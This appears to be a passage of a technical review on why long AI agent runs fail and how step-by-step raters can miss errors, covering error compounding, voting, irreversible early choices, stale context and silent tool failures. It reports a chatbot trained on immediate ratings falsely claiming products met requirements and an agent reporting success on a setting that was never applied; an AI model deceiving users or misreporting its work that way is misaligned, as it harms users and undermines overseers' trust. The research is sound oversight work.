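The result for thinking models is reassuring because most current agents reason before they act, but it comes from a toy task. Sinha and colleagues also read failed runs that other researchers had annotated on more realistic tests. They estimated that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world) looked like self-conditioning, though they concede that judging such steps is subjective.

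### Errors that come in clusters

In the software runs of TRAVERSE, Rahman and colleagues found that 3.0% of steps were wrong after a correct step, compared with 40.4% after a wrong step. A simple model can show how this affects the compounding formula. In the model, the agent errs at these rates, depending only on whether its last step was right or wrong. If x is the long-run share of wrong steps, then x = 0.030(1 − x) + 0.404x, so x = 4.8%.

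An agent that errs independently on 4.8% of its steps completes 30 steps without an error 23% of the time. The two-state agent makes as many errors overall but completes the 30 steps without one 39% of the time, because its errors are concentrated in fewer runs. When errors cluster like this, calculating pⁿ from the average error rate underestimates both how many runs are error-free and how badly the other runs go.

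Rahman and colleagues read the higher error rate after a wrong step as evidence that errors spread, but the same gap could arise even if no step influenced another. Suppose that 92% of runs are on tasks the agent handles well, with errors on 1% of steps, and 8% are on tasks that are too hard for it, with errors on half the steps. Within each run, the errors are independent. Pooling all the runs gives an error rate of about 3% after a right step and about 40% after a wrong one, because a wrong step probably comes from a run on a hard task.

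| How errors with the same 4.8% average arise | 30-step runs with no error | Wrong steps per run that has any |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, at the same rate in every run | 23% | 1.9 |
| Each error makes the next likelier | 39% | 2.4 |
| A few runs are much harder than the rest | 68% | 4.5 |

The real software runs that contain a marked mistake have about 2.8 wrong steps each. That is between the figures for the two clustered versions, so both effects may be at work, although differences in run length would also raise the number. Results from Rahman and colleagues give some further support to the idea that errors spread. A model that read the runs classified 58% of the mistakes in the first third of a run as new rather than consequences of earlier mistakes, but only 39% of those in the last third. Some decline was expected, since later mistakes have more earlier ones they could be blamed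 on.

Whether errors cause further errors affects how raters should respond. If they do, correcting the first one also prevents those it would have caused. If the task is too hard for the agent, the next step is just as likely to go wrong after a correction, so it would be better to stop the run or hand it to someone else.

Failed runs may also differ in how suddenly they go wrong. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) labels failed coding runs "cliff" or "erosion", which suggests that the chance of success fell suddenly in the first kind and gradually in the second. It lists twelve runs, six with each label, but they come from only six coding problems, so the even split may not hold elsewhere.

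### Why errors can grow with the square of the length

Long before language-model agents existed, researchers studied how one mistake leads to more in imitation learning, where a program learns a task by copying an expert. For example, a program might learn to steer a car from recordings of a good driver. The driver stays in the middle of the road, so the program gets almost no examples of what to do at the edge. Once it drifts there, it may make one mistake after another.

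*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that when a program learns by imitating an expert, the bound on the damage from its errors grows with the square of the task's length. Suppose the program gets a fraction ε of its decisions wrong in the situations the expert meets, the task has T steps, and each bad step adds a penalty of at most 1. The program's total penalty can then exceed the expert's by up to T²ε. At each of the T steps, the program has a chance of about ε of leaving the expert's path, and after that it may go wrong on every remaining step, of which there are at most T. Multiplying these gives T × ε × T.

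In the worst case, mistakes grow faster than the number of steps. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes problems that behave this way. In one example, a program predicts each item in a sequence from the item before it and is wrong 1% of the time when given the correct previous item. In use, it has to rely on its own previous prediction, so a mistake carries over. The paper's formula gives an average of about half a mistake in a sequence of 10 items and about 29 in a sequence of 100, compared with 0.1 and 1 if the errors were independent.

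Ross and colleagues' remedy is to let the program drive while it is still learning. An expert reviews the situations it encounters and says what they would have done in each. The program trains on all the expert's answers so far, then drives again, and the process repeats. After enough rounds, the extra cost is at most about uTε, which grows in proportion to the task's length T instead of its square. Here ε is the error rate in the situations the program encounters, and u is the most extra cost a single wrong decision can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The method did better than earlier approaches on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros.

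The guarantee depends on u, which is small if the expert can steer back to the middle of the road within a few steps. If a mistake can't be undone, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before. Correction during training therefore removes the added error from unfamiliar situations, but it can't reduce the harm from an irreversible mistake.

Language-model agents don't learn by copying one expert on one task, so the bounds don't apply to them directly. Still, self-conditioning looks like a version of the same problem, because the model does worse on records unlike those it learned from. The result for thinking models is consistent with this, since training by reward exposes a model to the consequences of its own output. A step rater who replaces a wrong action during a run may help in a similar way, by keeping the agent in situations it can handle. Even then, errors accumulate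 in proportion to the length of the run. An agent that errs on 1% of steps makes one mistake per 100 steps on average, as the basic formula assumed.

### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a language model to complete more than a million dependent steps. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. Models that try to write out the whole solution at once do well up to five or six disks and then fail. A model that errs once in a thousand moves has an even chance of getting through 693 moves without an error, and practically no chance of getting through all of them.

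Meyerson and colleagues used a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for every move. In each call, they gave the model the strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and asked for the next move and the resulting position. The software collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other, then carried it into the next call. It threw away any answer that was very long or in the wrong format.

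Voting works so well because it shrinks the error rate very quickly. If there is only one plausible wrong answer, the right one wins with probability pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ), where p is the chance that a single vote is right and k is the lead required. With an error rate of one in a thousand, roughly what the model achieved on short answers, a lead of three reduces the error rate to about one in a billion. Over a million moves, that leaves about a 0.1% chance of any error. With a lead of two, the whole run would have only about a 35% chance of finishing without an error. The lead needed grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so extremely long runs need only a few more votes per step.

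The calculation holds only if errors in repeated answers to the same step are independent. Meyerson and colleagues tested this by having the model answer the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice, and no step was wrong both times. In the full run, a few steps were hard to settle, including one that took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding badly formatted answers helped mainly by reducing the number of steps on which the first two answers were both wrong.

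Each step was easy to check because the strategy was fixed in advance, so every position had exactly one right move, and the answers were short enough for software to compare exactly. Every prompt contained the strategy and the full current state of the puzzle, so no step relied on remembered or outdated information. Voting took place before each move was carried out, so the only consequence of a wrong answer was an extra call.

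An ordinary agent step usually lacks most of these features. There are many good ways to write a function or answer a customer, so two sound answers rarely match exactly. An agent fixing a bug sees only the files it has opened. Meyerson and colleagues tested how well models carry out a given strategy. They list as future work finding the strategy and handling steps that differ in difficulty or have answers that can't be matched exactly. They also tried having models split up the task themselves, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers.

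Voting gave Sinha and colleagues only marginal gains on the running-total task, probably because their model kept its full history in context, so the same earlier mistakes influenced every vote on a turn.

### A few hard steps

In the basic formula, every step has the same chance of going wrong. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found that this is roughly true for the Towers of Hanoi, where o4-mini's error rate was no higher than 8% on any step with up to 12 disks. It is far from true for Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of pieces on a line have to swap places by sliding and jumping. Most moves in that puzzle had an error rate near zero, but o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few moves wrong more than half the time once the puzzle was large enough.

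An invented example shows why errors concentrated on one step are worse than the same number spread evenly. A puzzle has 195 moves, with an error rate of 0.1% on 194 of them and 60% on the remaining one. The average error rate is about 0.4%, and if every move had that rate, 45% of runs would succeed. With the uneven rates, only 33% do. Voting lowers the success rate further because it favours the more common answer, which is wrong on the hard move. With a required lead of three votes, the easy moves are almost certain to be right, but the right answer wins the hard move only 23% of the time, so about 23% of runs succeed.

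In Pushkin and Abbé's tests, o4-mini with voting solved 76% of puzzles with 11 pieces on each side but 16% of those with 12. More votes don't help, because the model keeps choosing the same wrong move. In their alternative, the model first gives several answers. If these disagree, it works out the next eight moves instead of one, starting both from the current position and from the previous one. This gives it a chance to notice a wrong move, which sometimes leads to an obvious contradiction a few moves later. With this method, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 13 pieces on each side. The model doesn't look ahead when all its first answers agree, so the method can't catch a wrong move they share.

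Pushkin and Abbé also found that different models tend to make errors on different moves, which suggests using a rater that differs from the model it reviews. A model reviewing a copy of itself is likely to approve the errors it would have made, so the catch rate r may be close to zero on the few steps that decide whether the run succeeds. A different model or a person has a better chance of catching those errors, even if its average accuracy is lower.

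### When no step is wrong but the total is

In all the calculations so far, a failed run contains at least one wrong step that a perfect rater would have caught. Small deviations can also add up to a failure even when each one is acceptable, as the records that the agent set aside did in the invented bicycle shop.

Suppose an agent has €10,000 to equip an office and plans ten purchases of €960 each, leaving €400 in reserve. Because prices change, the rater approves any purchase within 5% of its planned price. This is a sensible rule, since a €48 difference isn't a good reason to stop the work. But if every purchase costs 5% more than planned, each costs €1,008 and the total is €10,080, which is over budget even though every purchase followed the rule.

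The direction of the deviations matters more than their size. If each purchase were equally likely to be 5% over or 5% under, the deviations would mostly cancel out, and the total would exceed €10,000 only if all ten came in over, a 1 in 1,024 chance. But deviations in agent runs often share a cause. Prices may have generally risen since the agent made its plan, or the agent may always pick the slightly better product because the rule allows it. A tolerance that is harmless when deviations are random then has the same effect as raising the budget by 5%.

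A running total catches the problem, but sometimes too late. After nine purchases at €1,008 the agent has spent €9,072, which is still within budget. The tenth purchase goes over, although it costs no more than the first. Rejecting it keeps the agent within budget but leaves the office without its tenth item, so the task still fails. It would be better to divide up the reserve from the start, allowing an average overrun of €40 per purchase. The agent would then have to save on the second purchase, because the first was €48 over. This rule is a simple invariant, a condition that every approved step has to preserve.

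The economist Kahn (1966) argued in *The tyranny of small decisions* that many small choices can add up to an outcome that the people who made them would have rejected. The end of passenger trains in Ithaca, New York, first prompted the idea. Travellers who took the car were each deciding about one journey, and nobody asked them whether the town should lose its railway. In a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), Kahn imagines a hundred consumers who each choose a small option and together produce one a hundred times as large. They might well have voted against the large option if asked. He describes the consumer as "victimized by the narrowness of the contexts in which he exercises his sovereignty".

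A rater who sees one step at a time is in the same position as Kahn's consumer. But Kahn's choices are spread over many people who never meet, while an agent's steps are all in one log, so software can add up the deviations when they are measured in euros, records or hours. Many deviations can't be measured this way. If an agent makes a report slightly less cautious with each of ten edits, each edit may be acceptable but the total change is large, and the only way to check for it is to compare the tenth version directly with the original.

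## Why can an early choice look sound until much later?

A run can also fail because of a single early choice that no later step can make up for. In the invented bicycle shop, using the old customer numbers was such a choice. The table that used them worked well on Saturday, and the choice caused problems only because of the work the agent still had to do.

### What a rater has to estimate

The value of a state is the chance that the task still succeeds from there. It depends on the world state, the time and money left, and who does the remaining work, since a stronger agent may succeed where a weaker one would fail. When the run ends, the value is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed.

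To approve a step correctly, a rater has to estimate how much it changes the chance that the task succeeds, compared with the best alternative. The comparison matters because this chance can fall without anyone making a mistake. If an agent checks a disk and finds it almost full, success is less likely than it seemed, but checking was still the right step.

A validity check establishes that a command runs, that a file has the right format or that a price is below a limit. It covers the state the step produces but not the steps that have to follow.

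Suppose an agent has €6,000 to organise a two-day workshop for 40 people, with lunch on both days. Its first step is to book a room, and bookings are non-refundable. The rater checks that the room seats 40, is free on both days and costs no more than €3,500.

| | Library | Guild hall |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the room | €2,800 | €3,400 |
| Passes all three checks | Yes | Yes |
| Left for lunches | €3,200 | €2,600 |
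| Cheapest lunch available | €45, from the library's own caterer | €25, from any caterer |
| Cost of 80 lunches | €3,600 | €2,000 |
| Total | €6,400 | €5,400 |

The library is €600 cheaper, so a rater who compares prices will prefer it. But once the agent has booked the library, it can't feed 40 people within the budget, so the value of that state is zero. After booking the guild hall, the value might be 90% rather than 100%, because the affordable caterers could be busy on those dates.

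*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) argues more generally that an agent that picks each step by how good it looks at the time makes early commitments it can't undo, and can end up with a result arbitrarily worse than a planner's. Beam search, which keeps several promising plans open at once, offers no guarantee either, because it ranks the plans by the same short-sighted scores. If five cheaper rooms all had the library's catering rule, an agent that kept its five best-scoring options would drop the guild hall.

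Looking one step ahead can be enough to avoid such a trap. Here the agent would get a price for lunch before booking the room. One step of lookahead would miss a problem three steps further on. The paper concludes that an agent needs to evaluate future states, use those evaluations to make the present choice, and commit to only a little at a time.

In software tasks, evaluators can often copy a state, let the agent finish from there many times, and count the successes. A few reruns can tell a success rate of zero from one of 90%. Telling 50% from 52% takes about 5,000 reruns from each state, so this method finds fatal steps much more easily than slightly harmful ones. A rater who approves steps during a live run usually can't rerun anything and has to rely on judgement.

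### Could anyone have known?

Whether the library booking was a mistake depends on when someone could have found out about the catering rule.

If the booking page states the rule and the price of lunch, the cost was foreseeable. The rater needs only one multiplication to work it out, but has to think about lunch while approving a room. In a similar example from Wang and colleagues' HORIZON, a robot starts stacking blocks before clearing the space where they should stand. Reasoning and planning errors made up 46% of the first mistakes in TRAVERSE, and some of those were presumably foreseeable in the same way.

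If the booking page doesn't mention catering but a phone call would have settled the question, the agent could have discovered the cost. Suppose the rater knows that 30% of such venues insist on their own caterer. Without that rule, the agent would have €40 to spend on each lunch, so the library would be the better choice, with a 95% chance of success. Booking it without asking succeeds 0.7 × 95% = 66.5% of the time, which is worse than the guild hall's 90%. Calling first and then booking the better room succeeds 66.5% + 0.3 × 90% = 93.5% of the time. The call therefore raises the chance of success by 27 percentage points for an agent that would otherwise have booked the library.

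The third possibility is that the choice fails because of something that hadn't happened when the agent made it. Suppose the library allows any caterer when the agent books it, then signs an exclusive contract with one a month later. If 2% of venues do this, booking the library succeeds about 93% of the time and is still the better choice. About one run in fifty will then fail even though the booking was the right choice when the agent made it.

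These cases correspond to the three readings of "reasonable". If the agent could have foreseen the problem, the booking was unreasonable given the step and the run so far. If the agent would have had to look for the problem, the booking was unreasonable only if the rater also counts what the agent could have found out. If the problem depended on a later fact, the booking was reasonable on all three readings.

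### Agents that build on their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests whether coding agents can keep extending their own programs. Its 36 problems are divided into 196 checkpoints. At a problem's first checkpoint, the agent starts with an empty folder and writes a program to meet a specification. At each later checkpoint, it gets a new specification and its earlier code, but no record of its earlier reasoning. The specifications describe only the program's external behavior, so the agent has to choose the design, and it never sees the tests.

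In one problem, the agent writes a tool for searching source code. At the first checkpoint, the tool only has to find exact text and simple text patterns in Python files. The second checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++, the third searching by code structure, the fourth automatic fixes, and the fifth Go, Rust and Java. An agent that builds Python into every part of its program can pass the first checkpoint, but then faces rewrites at the second and fifth. Connecting each language through a common interface avoids those rewrites.

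The agent can partly foresee the drawbacks of building in Python, because the first specification already has a field for the language of each rule, although Python is the only value it accepts. But nothing in the specification suggests that the tool will later have to analyse the structure of code, and the agent has nobody to ask.

None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 29 of 196 checkpoints (14.8%). This measure is strict because tests from earlier checkpoints still count, so one lasting error can cause every later checkpoint to fail. But even when only the tests of a checkpoint's core behaviour count, the pass rate fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end, while the average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled.

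Orlanski and colleagues also measured the code's erosion and verbosity. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that is in functions with many branches. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%.

In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. By the end, it handled seven options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, because the agent never wrote a shared helper function. Adding another pair probably seemed easiest each time.

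The researchers compared the agents' code with versions of 473 Python projects sampled from their public histories. The agents' code was about twice as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose. Its erosion also rose about five times as fast between checkpoints as the projects' erosion did between sampled versions. That last comparison is shaky because each checkpoint adds a whole feature, while a change to a public project may fix a single line.

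Two prompts meant to improve quality were then tested on three GPT models. One listed bad habits to avoid, and the other told the agent to plan before writing code. Both produced cleaner code from the beginning, and the list of bad habits cut average erosion by 34% to 58%. But the code still got worse at about the same rate in every case but one. With the list of bad habits, GPT-5.4's code improved over time.

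The prompts raised costs by about 12% and slightly lowered the share of checkpoints where every test passed. Planning first didn't stop the decline, which isn't surprising, because the agent could plan only for the specification it had, and the requirements that caused problems were in specifications it hadn't seen.

### Is the early design to blame?

*SlopCodeBench* can't show that early design choices cause the later failures, because no arm of the study changes only the early design. Later checkpoints may simply be harder, and by then the programs are longer and may contain errors that the agent never noticed. Orlanski and colleagues don't swap in a reference solution between checkpoints because that would break the link between early decisions and later decay. Doing so in an additional arm, though, would have let them measure that link.

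Their own figures also give some reason for doubt. The correlation between erosion at one checkpoint and the pass rate at the next was −0.018, which is practically zero. Program length was a better predictor, at −0.212. Erosion was also correlated with a somewhat higher cost at the next checkpoint, at 0.167. So eroded code may make the next feature a little more expensive, but there's hardly any sign that it makes failure more likely.

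Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, tested coding agents on 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. The agents attempted the second and third changes in each sequence twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from the code they had produced themselves. The task and hidden tests were the same both times. Five coding systems, each run with two models, produced 1,996 pairs of attempts.

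Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer of the later tasks when they worked from their own code, with a gap of 4.0 points on the second change and 7.2 on the third. On the first change, where both versions start from the same code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction, so chance is unlikely to explain the later gap.

Most of the drop in performance when the agent built on its own code came from errors already in that code. In 68% of the pairs, the agent's code failed tests from earlier changes before the new task began, and the agent almost never repaired it. When its code passed all the earlier tests, the agent did about as well from its own code as from the developers'. The difference on the new task alone was −1.4 points (95% interval −4.0 to +1.1), so the agent's design may still have lowered its score slightly.

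Individual cases still show an early choice failing late. In one, the agent had to make a scheduling program work with Python 3, which lacks the xrange function the program used. The developers defined a replacement for the whole file, while the agent rewrote only the places that used xrange. Both versions passed the tests for this change and the next one. By the third change, the developers had added code that relied on their replacement, so 8 of 10 tests failed in the agent's version.

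Pan and colleagues conclude that the agent fixed the symptoms and missed the underlying requirement. That seems a little harsh, because the new code was written for the developers' version. A programmer working on the agent's version would probably have noticed the missing function immediately.

Newer models show a similar pattern. In *FeatureArc* (2026), Wang, Wu and colleagues at Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong had ten agents build features in 2 to 10 stages, with each stage building on the agent's own earlier code. Across all agents, 62.7% of runs passed the first stage, but only 28.5% ended with the whole feature working. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing the first stage in 83.6% of runs and finishing with the whole feature working in 49.3%.

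Agents passed the tests for a stage's new behaviour 70.2% of the time if they had passed the previous stage and 22.6% if they had failed it. In runs that had passed every earlier stage, the pass rate did not trend downward. This result may be too optimistic, since the runs that get that far are more likely to be on easy tasks.

FeatureArc also examines why the hidden tests failed in 60 stages where the agent had checked its work against every requirement and found nothing wrong. The behaviour that failed first was stated in a specification in 34 cases, followed from the specifications in 12, and followed from the existing code in 14. In all 60 cases, the agent needed no information that became available only later, partly because FeatureArc had removed tasks whose tests required unspecified behaviour.

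Many problems that look like late effects of an early choice are therefore probably early errors that a better test would have caught at the time. But this explanation remains largely untested for large design choices, like building one language into a whole program. The developers' changes in Pan and colleagues' study had a median length of 17 lines and were made to projects that already had a design. Nobody appears to have given agents both a good and a bad early design for the same *SlopCodeBench* problem and compared the results.

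*EvoCode-Bench* (2026) tests agents over many rounds of changing requirements. In the first three rounds, agents passed 43.2% of the rounds that extended earlier work, 31.9% of those that corrected it, and 24.5% of those that conflicted with it. This fits the idea that earlier work gets in the way when requirements change, but conflicting requirements may also be harder to implement from scratch, and these pass rates can't separate the two effects.

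### Judging after the consequences

A rater who approves a step right after it happens has to predict its consequences. The rater could instead wait to see them, or simulate them first. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this on shopping advice in *RLHS*.

Chatbots often learn from human feedback, where people compare answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways of judging an answer. Its foresight value is how well the user expects things to turn out after the conversation. Its hindsight value, in their method, is how well things turn out when a separate model simulates the result. A chatbot can raise the foresight value just by making the user too optimistic.

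In their main test, Liang and colleagues gave the chatbot a table of product features that the shopper could learn about only by asking. They trained some chatbots on ratings given right after the conversation and others on ratings given once the rater had learned how the purchase turned out. A language model played both the shopper and the rater. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the real benefit to the shopper fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had the required 8K resolution when neither did.

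They then had 200 people use the trained chatbots and rate them from 1 to 5, both before and after learning whether the product met their needs.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |
| Real benefit, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |

Before they learned the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost the same, so their ratings couldn't show which one had helped them.

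This result applies most clearly to drawbacks that could have been found at the time. The television already lacked 8K resolution when the shopper gave the first rating, and the shopper could have seen this in the table. The study also covers a single purchase after a short conversation, which is much simpler than a long agent run. Liang and colleagues say that tasks with many stages will need simulations that adapt as the situation develops.

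Judging a step by its actual outcome can also penalize a good choice. If the library signs its exclusive catering contract after the booking, a rater who sees the result will mark the booking as a mistake, although it was the best choice at the time. An agent trained on such ratings would learn to avoid good choices that happened to go badly. Simulation can reduce this problem because a rater can average many possible outcomes to estimate the value of the state. The estimate is only as good as the simulator. If the simulator omits the fact that some venues require their own caterer, it will miss the cases where that rule leaves a workshop without lunch.

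Liang and colleagues worry less about a simulator's mistakes, because the mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot says and so give it no reason to mislead anyone. This is a good argument that simulation discourages deception, but it doesn't make the predictions accurate, which a rater who approves steps also needs.

### Committing too early

It can help to delay a choice when its consequences are hard to predict. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) describes the trade-off for agents that can see only part of their surroundings. Committing to a long plan risks failed actions if one of the agent's assumptions is wrong, while planning one step at a time requires many more model calls.

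An agent can also commit to an interpretation of its task without taking any action that a rater could reject. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) calls this commitment premature if it rules out a useful change of mind. To measure how early agents settle, the study runs the same task several times with some randomness and compares the model's internal activations at the same step. It treats very similar activations across the runs as a sign that the model has settled.

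Similar activations across separate runs could suggest to a rater that the agent has stopped considering alternatives, but they can't show that its interpretation is wrong. The activations may also be similar because the task has only one sensible interpretation. And since the method compares runs with each other, it doesn't show whether the agent changed its interpretation during any single run.

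Design choices in software can be just as hard to spot. An agent writes one function after another, and the design follows from them. It rarely proposes a choice such as building Python into the whole program. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement* (2026) cites work by Konrad and colleagues, who found that coding agents make architectural decisions that nobody reviews as such, and that changing only the wording of a prompt led to structurally different programs for the same task. A rater may therefore approve every function without being asked to approve the design.

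An agent needs less foresight when it can undo a choice. Suppose the library allows free cancellation for a week. The agent can book it, call about catering the next day and switch to the guild hall if necessary. If the guild hall is still available, the chance of success is close to the 93.5% the agent would have had by calling first. A rater can therefore safely approve this booking, though they should have refused the non-refundable one.

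For this reason, many approval rules are stricter about irreversible actions, such as deleting a backup. But a choice can become irreversible through a series of actions that are each reversible. In the bicycle shop, changing the numbering would have taken a minute on Saturday morning, but each batch of copied records made it harder. Each batch could be undone, so a rule that stopped the agent before irreversible actions would have allowed them all.

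## How do steps come to rest on contradictory pictures of the world?

A rater who reads an agent's record knows no more about the state of the world than the agent does. If the agent receives an outdated or misleading response, its next step can follow sensibly from that response and still do damage. The rater approves the step because it fits the agent's account of the world, but that account is wrong. This is why nobody in the bicycle shop objected to copying from a standby that had stopped updating. Wang and colleagues also include misread surroundings among their categories of failure.

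### A value that changes after the agent reads it

*When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) gives an example from an online shop. An agent reads a settings file in which orders of 100 or more ship free. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50 without the agent seeing the change. When a user asks whether an order of 60 ships free, the agent says no because it is still using the old threshold. A rater sees the file with the threshold of 100, the order of 60 and a correct comparison.

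A response in the record is stale, by their definition, if the agent would get a different one by reading the same source again. A stale response looks exactly like a fresh one, so a rater can't detect it from the record.

One experiment tested how agents handle files that change during a task. It used 40 questions from HotpotQA, with the documents needed to answer each one in a folder. A fact in the documents was altered before the agent read it, then restored afterward. Claude Sonnet 5 answered 20 of the 40 questions correctly, GLM 5.2 answered 15 and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 24. All three answered every question correctly when the files were left unchanged.

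Telling the agents that a file had changed raised the scores only to 26, 23 and 31. GLM 5.2 was right in 17 of the 18 cases where it reread the file after the notice, but in only 6 of the 22 where it didn't. All three models reached 40 when software replaced the outdated text in the record, or removed it and made the agent read the file again. The test suits this remedy because every change went through a route the software monitored.

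An agent may not use a record even when it is up to date. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), agents could see the latest value in 55 test episodes and acted on it in 30 of them.

Agents also keep using commands that have stopped working. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) changes its tools' commands partway through a task and counts calls to commands that are no longer valid. Invalid calls ranged from 0.93 per task for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 3.67 for Qwen 3.6 27B. Adding a memory cut Qwen's number to 2.05 but raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 2.38 to 2.76, perhaps because the memory preserved the old commands.

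### A failed command that looks like a success

*SilentProbe* (2026) examines commercial web services that agents use as tools. One service accepts "full_time" and "volunteer" as job types but doesn't recognise "internship". Instead of rejecting the word, it returns an empty list and a success code. An agent looking for internships will take the empty list to mean that there are none, and a rater will see a sensible search that found nothing. In tests of five vendors, silent failures occurred 21 times where a vendor described the allowed values only in prose, and never where software could check them.

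Commands that change something can fail in the same way. In a case from *OfficePrism* (2026), a user asks an agent to turn off automatic email replies. The agent picks the right account and tool, gets no error and reports success, quoting the time of the update. But it has sent the new setting as text, and the software treats any non-empty text as "on". The replies keep going out, while the rater sees the correct tool and a confirmation.

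Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured how often agents notice such problems by inserting a single fault into runs on 24 multi-step tasks. Six models treated the fault as a problem in 91.3% of runs when it was an error message, but in only 58.8% when it was a plausible wrong value. The models also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs where nothing was wrong, so some of the 58.8% may be false alarms. Models with extended reasoning noticed fewer faults than their counterparts without it. In two of the models, telling them to check every result made no difference. Newer models may do better, but *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) also found that agents' behaviour after a failure depended almost entirely on whether the tool signalled it.

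A truthful confirmation can also mislead an agent. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on filling in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, by looking up the right value for each square. In 393 of the 1,074 runs that agents declared finished (37%), the grid held a wrong value that the tool had confirmed as set. The confirmation meant only that the tool had stored the value, not that the value was correct. In a second test, with simulated everyday apps, all 72 database changes reported as successful had taken effect, so false confirmations are probably much rarer than truthful confirmations of wrong values.

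Pakhomov and colleagues then measured how much harm false confirmations do. They stopped runs just after a change to the database, controlled whether the change was actually present and whether the response reported success, and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 finish the task. When the change was missing, the models completed 28% of tasks after a success message and 45% after a failure message. When the change was present, they completed 49% after a success message and 38% after a failure message.

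### Two records of the same fact

*Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) describes a design agent, a fabrication agent and a cost agent that work on one steel beam and each keep their own record of its length. The design agent lengthens the beam from 1 m to 1.2 m, but the cost agent's record still lists 1 m, so it orders steel using a quote for the old length. A rater sees an order that matches the quote. A single agent can cause the same problem by changing a price in a database but not in the price list it consults later.

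Comparing the records two at a time doesn't always reveal a contradiction. Suppose the agents convert the length from metres to millimetres, then to inches, then back to metres, and one of them divides by 25 instead of 25.4. Each conversion looks plausible, but 1 m comes back as 1.016 m. In one of Heng's experiments, agents that each saw only part of the data had to match entries across several catalogues. In 9 of 40 merges, they treated two different things as the same. Checks between pairs of catalogues never caught these errors. A check across all the catalogues removed all nine, but made the merge somewhat worse.

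### A summary that replaces an observation

Suppose an agent for an equipment hire company reads that the company owns 12 projectors and that customers have booked 9 of them until Friday. The record then gets too long, and compaction leaves only "12 projectors in stock". When a customer asks for ten on Thursday, the agent accepts. It believes that 12 are free, but only 3 are. The rater sees the stock figure and an order below it. The summary is accurate, but it leaves out the fact that mattered. (Compaction can drop an instruction in the same way.)

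Software that detects changed files won't catch this, because nothing has changed. Liu and colleagues also note that their software doesn't correct summaries, plans or decisions that an agent has already derived from a stale response.

How a summary describes a mistake also affects how well the next model does. Pakhomov and colleagues took 319 runs in which an agent had stored a wrong value and handed the rest of each task to another model. In one version, they added a note that identified the mistake and gave the correct value. The new model then got 66% of the next few squares right, compared with 51% after a note with no useful content. In another version, they rewrote the record so that the agent appeared to have stored the correct value already. This lowered the score to 44%, compared with 50% for the original record. The new model may have treated the square as finished, but the two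 versions also differ in where the value appears and who seems to have supplied it, so the cause isn't certain.

### Someone else changes the state in between

An agent's own changes can also be reversed after it makes them. Suppose an agent for a phone company turns on roaming for a customer and gets a confirmation, but another program then turns it off. Relying on the confirmation, the agent tells the customer that roaming is on. The rater sees a confirmed change followed by what looks like an accurate report of it.

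Heng tested this with phone-company tasks from τ²-Bench by quietly reversing a change the agent had made. Agents whose software checked the rules only at the time of each call scored 0.07 out of 1 on average. When the software noticed the reversal and notified the agent, the agent redid the change in all 15 runs. Heng works at Tote AI and designed both the software and the test, but the result makes sense because the agents were able to make the repair and only needed to be told it was necessary.

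### When an approval goes stale

A rater's decision can become outdated just as a response can. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a team that may spend 10 credits a day and has already spent 9. Two agents each ask to transfer 1 credit. If a program checks both requests before either transfer goes through, it approves both, and the team ends up spending 11. The transfers come from different accounts, so nothing about the accounts reveals a conflict.

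Human review leaves more time for this to happen. Suppose an agent asks a manager to approve a transfer of the last credit, and another agent spends that credit while the manager is deciding. The approval was right for the budget the manager saw but is wrong by the time the transfer runs. Peng calls this a stale approval.

The proposed remedy, MasuGate, is a program that runs between the agents and the database. It checks its rules against current values, such as the team's spending today, which it reads directly from the database. The people who maintain the database declare which shared quantities each rule and action depends on. When a request arrives, MasuGate locks those quantities, checks the rule and carries out the action before releasing the lock. Nothing can change the budget between the check and the transfer, and requests that involve other budgets can continue. The result must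 be the same as if the actions had run one at a time, each checked against the state just before it.

This works for automatic checks, but a lock that lasts until a manager answers can hold up everyone else. MasuGate therefore has three ways to handle a pending approval. Peng tested them against locking everything, with each approval taking one second and other requests competing for the same budgets.

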